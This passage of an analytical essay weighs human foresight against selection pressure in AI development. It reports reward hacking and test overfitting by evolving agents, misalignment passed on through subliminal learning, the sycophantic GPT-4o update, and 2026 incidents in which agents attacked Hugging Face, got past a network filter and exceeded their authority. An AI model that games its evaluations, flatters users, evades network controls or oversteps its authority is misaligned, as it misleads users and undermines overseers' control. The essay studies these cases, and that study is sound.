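If the suggestions are already good, asking for many and keeping the best might work as well as running the full loop. This approach selects only once, at the end, while the full loop selects repeatedly so that later suggestions can build on earlier successes.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared the two approaches on nine mathematical problems that DeepMind had used for AlphaEvolve. DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so the comparison used ShinkaEvolve, a similar public system. Each method had a budget of 20 dollars for language models. Independent suggestions beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied with it on two. A second simple method showed the model a few earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran without errors. It beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems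 and tied with it on two.

The second method had inheritance but did not favour high-scoring parents. Its success suggests that much of the gain on such problems comes from the model's suggestions rather than from careful selection of parents. The comparison is limited because the researchers could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem. On the problem of spheres in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the simple methods 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so this gap doesn't show how much selection matters either.

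*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a different result from a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method used 64 suggestions from the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Independent suggestions brought little improvement after the first few, whereas the evolutionary versions kept improving.

Some arithmetic shows how both results can be right. Suppose a good program needs three improvements, each of which raises the score on its own. If a suggestion has a 10 per cent chance of containing each one, one suggestion in a thousand contains all three, and 64 independent suggestions have about a 6 per cent chance of producing the program. If the system keeps each improvement when it appears, that chance rises above 99 per cent.

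Suppose a better model includes each improvement 60 per cent of the time. More than a fifth of its suggestions contain all three, so at least one of 64 independent suggestions is almost certain to succeed, and evolution adds almost nothing. If random edits include each improvement only once in 10,000 attempts, 64 of them will almost certainly fail with or without evolution. Repeated selection is most valuable when suggestions are fairly good but rarely solve the whole problem at once. This would fit the two experiments, because Gideoni and colleagues gave their simple methods a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the tasks also differed.

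Even where evolution keeps raising the score, a simpler method may be able to do the same. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard optimisation method and 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the result matched or beat the best score of the complete run. In one case, the evolutionary run had reached 0.521 after 100 steps, and adjusting an intermediate program raised its score to 0.886. The language model's early suggestions still mattered because they supplied the structure of these programs, but many of the later steps were an inefficient way to tune numbers.

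Few developers of AI systems that propose changes run the comparisons needed to tell whether evolution beats independent sampling. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 was compared, on an equal budget, with random search or with a search that kept restarting from the beginning. The paper also cites Oved and colleagues, who found that the ranking of search strategies can reverse when the budget changes, so a claim that evolution beats independent sampling needs to state the budget.

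The largest effect that Gideoni and colleagues measured came from people reformulating a problem. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best bound in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

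On these short mathematical problems, most of the measured gain therefore comes from good suggestions and a good problem statement. Repeated selection contributes much more when solutions have to build up over several steps, as in the network experiment and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### AI systems that do research on AI

AlphaEvolve's faster rule for training Gemini is a small example of an AI system doing AI research, since Gemini models suggested the changes. Novikov and colleagues report that the system cut the time needed to optimise this kind of code from months of engineering to days of automated experiments. The evaluator was unusually good because a clock can measure exactly how long a calculation takes, and changing how the work is divided doesn't change the answer.

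AI companies now use such systems on less clearly defined problems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, so some of the increase could reflect how the models rate work like their own. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

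The two findings are compatible. If AI systems did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, development would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work, including the experiments needed to test ideas, would limit the speed. AI systems can therefore make a large share of the suggestions long before development speeds up to match.

In August 2026, Anthropic described automated alignment researchers, AI systems that work on how to make AI behave as people intend. Judging the quality of this work is harder than timing a calculation. If developers use the results to train later models, mistakes in judging them could affect the models' character as well as their speed.

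### Whose foresight guides the changes?

A diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper shows a human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?". In this division of labour, people set the goal and the system supplies foresight about how to reach it. Boudry makes a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had presented as a step towards evolution without human control. He replied that people had set both benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. He is right about that system. People also wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, which the agents could not change.

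Some other systems give agents more control. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, for example, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This favours agents whose descendants do well, even if their own scores are ordinary. In both approaches people can still supply the benchmark, so more control over the search doesn't by itself give agents control over its goal.

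The people who set the goal don't have perfect foresight either. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent many months finding out by trial and error which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions, and they often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results.

Once a run begins, the system optimises the evaluator's score rather than the human goal, and the two can differ. When they do, Lo and Zhao's model shows that more search only brings the system to the wrong target sooner. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs from programming contests on hidden test cases. Two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, improving the visible score without a matching improvement on the hidden tests. On one problem, a system's rating fell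 by 1,610 points on the hidden tests although its visible score had risen. One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score without fixing the fault the score was meant to measure.

The proposing model can also influence its successors through its own habits and preferences. In AlphaEvolve, a user can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity, and use those grades to guide the search. The model can also write some of its own instructions, which then evolve alongside the programs. Its preferences then help determine which suggestions survive, so they affect selection as well as variation. If the same model makes and grades the suggestions, an arbitrary preference could spread without lowering any score.

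How much of its character a model can pass on in this way depends on what its successors inherit. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs at Google is a formula of a few lines that an engineer can read and check, so it has little room for hidden preferences. Training data has far more room for them. Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and that text can carry traits that no reader would notice.

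Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers, which it did using only numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on these sequences and asked it for its favourite animal. It chose the owl about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent before the training. They also generated numbers with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the rest still gave some misaligned answers.

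The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student were different kinds of model, so the numbers can't have contained a message about owls that any model could decode. The researchers explain the effect through gradient descent. If two models start from the same weights, a small step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. The student then picks up other traits of the teacher as well.

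This is inheritance of an acquired trait, but nobody aimed for it. The numbers suited the researchers' stated task, and a test of the student's ability to continue sequences would have found nothing wrong. The experiments are artificial, because the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference and then looked for it in the student. They show that such inheritance can happen but don't measure how often it does in commercial models. A developer can block this route by choosing a teacher and student that started from different weights, though the student can still learn the teacher's visible mistakes.

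## Whether foresight removes selection pressure or redirects it

A developer who knows about subliminal learning can start the student model from different weights than the teacher's, so that the student never picks up the teacher's love of owls. This is the most direct use of foresight, because the unwanted variant is never made and doesn't have to be weeded out. But it works only against problems that someone has predicted, and it has no effect on the variants that do appear.

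Foresight can also change the rule people use to decide which variants to keep. Suppose a company expects flattery to harm its users. It can test each new assistant and refuse to release any that scores above 0.3 on a flattery scale from 0 to 1. Users may like flattery as much as before, but the company's test now selects against it.

The company's test doesn't apply to its competitors. If a rival releases a more flattering assistant and customers prefer it, the careful company will have less money to develop its next model. Customers are then selecting among companies, and therefore among the companies' aims. A designer who predicts exactly what a model will do and decides against releasing it can still lose customers to a competitor who made the same prediction and released the model anyway.

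### Hendrycks's argument from competition

This outer contest is central to Hendrycks's argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from two premises: natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safeguards. By selfish behaviour he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no plan when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

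Hendrycks illustrates the argument with an invented story. Companies give AI agents broad goals and restrictions, such as not breaking the law. Some less responsible companies only tell their agents not to get caught breaking it. An agent under the weaker rule can do everything its law-abiding rival can, and can also occasionally profit from a crime that nobody will detect. Other companies copy the more successful agent or become less competitive, even though no one in the story wants AI systems in general to become dishonest.

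He thinks competition has already made AI less safe by making it harder to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its reasoning is harder to follow, and large language models are even harder to understand. Developers accepted each loss of transparency because the new methods worked better. This history is good evidence that developers tend to choose performance over transparency when the two conflict. It is weaker evidence that selfishness evolves in AI, since a system can be hard to understand without doing anything to spread itself.

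Hendrycks also predicts that certain traits, including usefulness and the mere appearance of usefulness, will arise in many separate lineages of AI, as eyes did in animals. People who reward an assistant for correct answers are rewarding the answers they believe to be correct. If they are mistaken, they reward the assistant for agreeing with the mistake, so training could produce assistants that tell users what they want to hear. He published this prediction two years before OpenAI withdrew a model for doing so.

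Hendrycks argues in an appendix that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", even though people choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders do. His reason is that a manager who adopts the most competitive agent is choosing what the market requires, not what she would ideally want. A developer who does select against selfish traits may produce agents that spread less well, and other people can still build ones that spread better. The choice may also come too late. Once companies depend on an agent, they may be no more able to replace it than to shut down the internet and build a more secure one.

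Foresight doesn't necessarily help here. In another of his examples, two countries are at war. One country's leaders estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, but they are certain to lose the war if the enemy does this and they don't. They may accept the risk even though they have foreseen it correctly. The race depends on foresight, because each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

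According to Hendrycks, anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible in AI has to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different agents, and that competition will be weak. Those conditions affect how strong selection is, but they don't determine which traits it favours. Competition among greyhound breeders, for example, produces fast dogs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, says that selection favours fitter technologies "for good and bad". Hendrycks's conclusion that competition will produce selfish AI also requires selfish agents to do better in the market, which depends on what buyers, courts and regulators reward. He says that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competition and thwart natural selection.

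### Alchian and Penrose on firms

Economists had a similar dispute about companies in the middle of the twentieth century. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, rather than by the calculations in economic theory. That raised the question of why anyone should trust a theory whose calculations managers don't make. In *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Levallois (2008) says that some historians see a paper by Armen Alchian as one of the last contributions to this controversy.

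Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict a good deal without knowing what managers think, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their managers intended. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if it could have made a larger profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race in which everyone is loafing.

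Alchian asks the reader to imagine thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded drivers can set off again and the traffic pattern changes, although no driver has chosen a new route. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without asking the drivers about their choices.

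Something similar can happen when wages rise, even if no firm changes its workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm will use less labour than the average firm did before.

Long success doesn't prove foresight. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of people toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may likewise owe its survival to luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started out and what risks they took.

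Alchian accepted that people plan, but he wrote that motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary". Managers copy firms that seem successful, and some innovate by accident when they copy badly. He also thought that how likely people are to try an action is related to how likely it is to succeed, which Kronfeldner would call partial coupling.

Edith Penrose, an economist later known for her theory of how firms grow, replied in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She objected that people run firms and make deliberate choices, so a theory that ignores their purposes leaves out most of what needs explaining, including competition itself. Animals compete because they multiply faster than their food supply, whereas new firms enter a market because people want to make money. She added that a firm which can choose may try to change its surroundings as well as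 adapt to them. Levallois links her scepticism about biological analogies to her values as well as her science, and to her defence of the scholar Owen Lattimore during the McCarthy period, which may explain her scepticism but doesn't affect whether she was right.

The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Alchian explains which firms remain once people have tried various things, and Penrose explains why they tried those things and why the conditions for survival may change. Both arguments apply to AI, but Alchian's is harder to apply to AI than to an ordinary market. His method works best with many varied firms, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the decisions of a few people matter a great deal. Profit is also a poor guide to survival in this industry. OpenAI lost money for years while investors paid for its growth because they expected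 profits later. The investors' foresight, good or bad, therefore helped determine which companies survived.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can lead to results that no company intended, but they deny that competition has to favour dangerous products. Their main examples are aviation and nuclear power.

Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Better engineering and regulation contributed, as did passengers, who avoid airlines they consider unsafe. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the inquiry exposed serious failures in the airline's security. The legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

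Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting the major accidents. Its critics had predicted that companies would compete to build cheap reactors quickly and let safety standards slip. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think the safety rules have become too strict.

These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich add that competition improves safety only if consumer preferences, regulation or liability make safety profitable. Airline passengers may have helped make it profitable, because they can read about a crash and choose another airline. Electricity customers usually can't choose which reactor supplies their power, so nuclear safety probably depended more on regulators. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence that regulation improves safety than that competition does.

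A simple calculation shows how large the penalty for carelessness has to be. Suppose a careless company grows 20 per cent faster than its careful rivals with each release, but one release in ten causes a disaster that people can trace to it. If the disaster costs it half its business, the careless company still pulls ahead in the long run. In general, it falls behind only if

*p* × log(1 / (1 − *d*)) > log(1 + *g*),

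where *p* is the chance of a disaster per release, *d* is the share of its business that a disaster costs it and *g* is its growth advantage. In this example, *d* has to exceed about 84 per cent. If only one release in a hundred causes a disaster, even a loss of 99.99 per cent isn't enough. Rare disasters therefore restrain a company only if they can put it out of business, as Lockerbie helped to do to Pan Am. Regulators can avoid this problem by inspecting products in advance, because a company then pays for carelessness every time and not only when it is unlucky.

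For some harms, *d* is close to zero because nobody connects the harm to the product. A plane crash happens at a known time and place and is investigated, but if a flattering assistant encourages someone to leave a good job, the user may never blame the assistant and may even rate it highly.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge another difference between reactors and AI. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, and regulators can write rules for each one. General-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. They reply that such wide use will also lead to many kinds of testing and regulation, so people will select AI systems by many standards. That is plausible for the traits that people test, but users respond to every trait they notice, including ones that nobody has written a test for.

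### Selection after release

Müller and colleagues raise the related objection that even if a developer selects its models carefully, its standards apply only to the first of several rounds of selection. Platforms, users and adversaries select among the models again after release. Platforms decide which models to offer and promote, users decide which ones to keep using, and criminals look for the ones that serve them best.

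Boudry answers, as he did about crops and dog breeds, that selection by many people is still not blind. This doesn't settle whether the developer's foresight controls the result. A fraudster who tries ten models and keeps the one that writes the most convincing letters is using foresight, but for a purpose the developer opposes. If many fraudsters do the same and share their modified versions, models will improve at fraud even though no developer wanted that.

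Boudry notes in Quillette that the distinction Müller and colleagues draw between breeders and ecosystems resembles his own between domestication and blind evolution. Selection after release doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people make every choice but nobody decides what the combined result should be. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want "absolute and complete" centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of AI agents that replicate themselves. Neither measure would prevent selection after release, because a company with full control of its models could still copy the one its customers like best.

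In the same essay, Boudry argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving people, because its future doesn't depend on it, whereas a moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works. This is a good reason not to attribute a selfish motive to the model, but it is too strong as a claim about successive versions of a model. If a company trains or chooses its next version by users' ratings, a version that gives users a falsely good impression has better prospects than one that doesn't. Neither the model nor the moth needs a goal of its own for selection to favor deception.

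### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described such a case in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

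OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The company decides how much weight each signal gets. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes to improve the use of memory and fresher data.

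Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, the company said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal takes away one point for each unit of flattery and users' ratings add three. If the ratings have a share *s* of the total weight, each unit of flattery changes the score by

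3*s* − (1 − *s*) = 4*s* − 1.

When signals that favour agreement carry 0.1 of the total weight, each unit of flattery lowers the score by 0.6 points, so training reduces flattery. If three changes each add another 0.1, the signals carry 0.4 of the weight and each unit of flattery raises the score by 0.6 points. Flattery would still lower the score after any one of the changes alone, so someone who tested them one at a time would approve all three, then combine them into a model whose training rewards flattery.

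Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

The testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update over these impressions despite favourable measurements. It released it because users had responded well to the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

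OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI controlled every copy of this model and decided which version people would use. Nobody there wanted a sycophantic assistant. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. It was also researching related problems, but had not yet made that research part of its pre-launch checks. The company had therefore foreseen the general danger, but not that these particular changes would cause it. Boudry and Friederich are right that this was not blind evolution, but the sycophantic version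 still beat the less sycophantic one in the trial, and OpenAI released it for that reason.

The episode also shows that users don't simply want flattery. Their ratings helped cause the problem, but their feedback after the release helped lead OpenAI to reverse it. People may reward an agreeable answer when they judge it by itself and still dislike an assistant that agrees with everything. A company that measures only the first reaction will select for behavior its customers don't want in the long run.

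Afterwards OpenAI changed its rules for choosing which versions to keep. It said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when user trials look good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try new versions earlier. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up ratings, which it still described as often useful. Users' liking for agreeable answers could therefore still affect training, although the new tests would work against it. This resembles the Price equation example, in which the designers' cut to flattery offset selection without ending it. If the new tests miss some forms of sycophancy, training could also settle on those forms, much as Lo and Zhao's lineage settles on a mistaken evaluator's target.

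### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Restoring an old version for a few days does a company little harm. Stopping work on new models while rivals carry on may do much more harm, so it is a better test of whether a company's aims can withstand competition.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for its models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

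Hendrycks's argument fits this change well, because Anthropic made its response to a danger depend on its rivals' position. The change differs from Alchian's account because Anthropic revised its own rule before the market had eliminated a company for pausing. When managers can foresee which choices would put them at a competitive disadvantage, they may abandon those choices in advance, and selection pressure then takes effect faster than it would through bankruptcies.

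OpenAI's decisions later in the year suggest the opposite. In July it found that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

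The second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

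Shelving a finished model is strong evidence that a developer can put its own standards above the commercial reasons for a release. It is weaker evidence that a developer can put them above customers' preferences, because an agent that exceeds its authority endangers whoever uses it, and most customers would probably have rejected this trait too. Flattery is a harder case because customers may reward it. The pauses also followed incidents, so they are better evidence that OpenAI could respond to trouble than that it could predict it. The shelved model may still have successors, which could inherit much of its training.

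Some competitors went ahead with new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, had held back. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Pausing puts a lab at less of a disadvantage when its rivals pause too, so these decisions don't show what OpenAI would have done if no other lab had paused.

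Penrose's point about changing the environment also applies here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A company that would fall behind if it were more careful than its rivals has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it can change the competition only as far as the companies honour it.

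In early October it was too soon to tell what companies had lost by pausing. OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. If it loses customers to companies that kept training, Hendrycks's argument will look stronger. If customers and investors stay, or prefer a company that has shown it will pause, the case will look more like aviation.

### How to tell removal from redirection

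None of these cases follows a single trait over many releases. A useful test would track a trait that designers oppose but users reward, such as flattery, to see whether it falls, holds steady or rises from one release to the next. It would also have to measure whether users still reward the trait, since it could fall because they stopped.

| Flattery across releases | Do users still reward it? | Most likely explanation |
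|---|---|---|
| Falls | No | The pressure from users has gone |
| Falls | Yes | Designers are outweighing the pressure |
| Holds | Yes | The two roughly balance |
| Rises | Yes | Users' rewards are outweighing the designers' aim |

Only the first row describes a case where users stop selecting for flattery, and foresight need not be the cause, since users may have grown tired of it. In the second row, flattery would probably return if the designers relaxed their efforts. Someone could check this by looking at releases in which a company changed its reward signals or dropped a test.

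Redirection would show up as a difference between tests. Suppose flattery falls on a company's own test, which looks for excessive praise, while independent researchers find that the assistant increasingly avoids telling users they are wrong. Users' preference for agreement would then still be shaping the model, but in a way the company's test doesn't detect. To find such a shift, the researchers would need questions that developers had never seen and so could not train on. They would also have to use the same questions for every release, or a change in the questions might look like a change in the model.

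Measuring what users reward is harder. Researchers could show people pairs of equally correct answers that differ in how flattering they are, without saying which model wrote them. Since the GPT-4o episode suggests that first reactions can mislead, the researchers should also ask the same people weeks later which assistant they would rather keep. They would need data from several companies too, because even if every company made its own model less flattering, the assistants people use could become more flattering on average as customers moved to the most flattering one.

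Unreleased versions also matter. If a company builds ten candidates and releases the one that flatters users least, its designers are doing a lot of selection that the public record doesn't show. If all ten score low on flattery, the designers have learned to prevent the trait, and the final choice matters much less.

A company could collect such a series quickly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, all focused on personality and helpfulness, in about a year. But its account of the April update doesn't give a sycophancy score for any of them.
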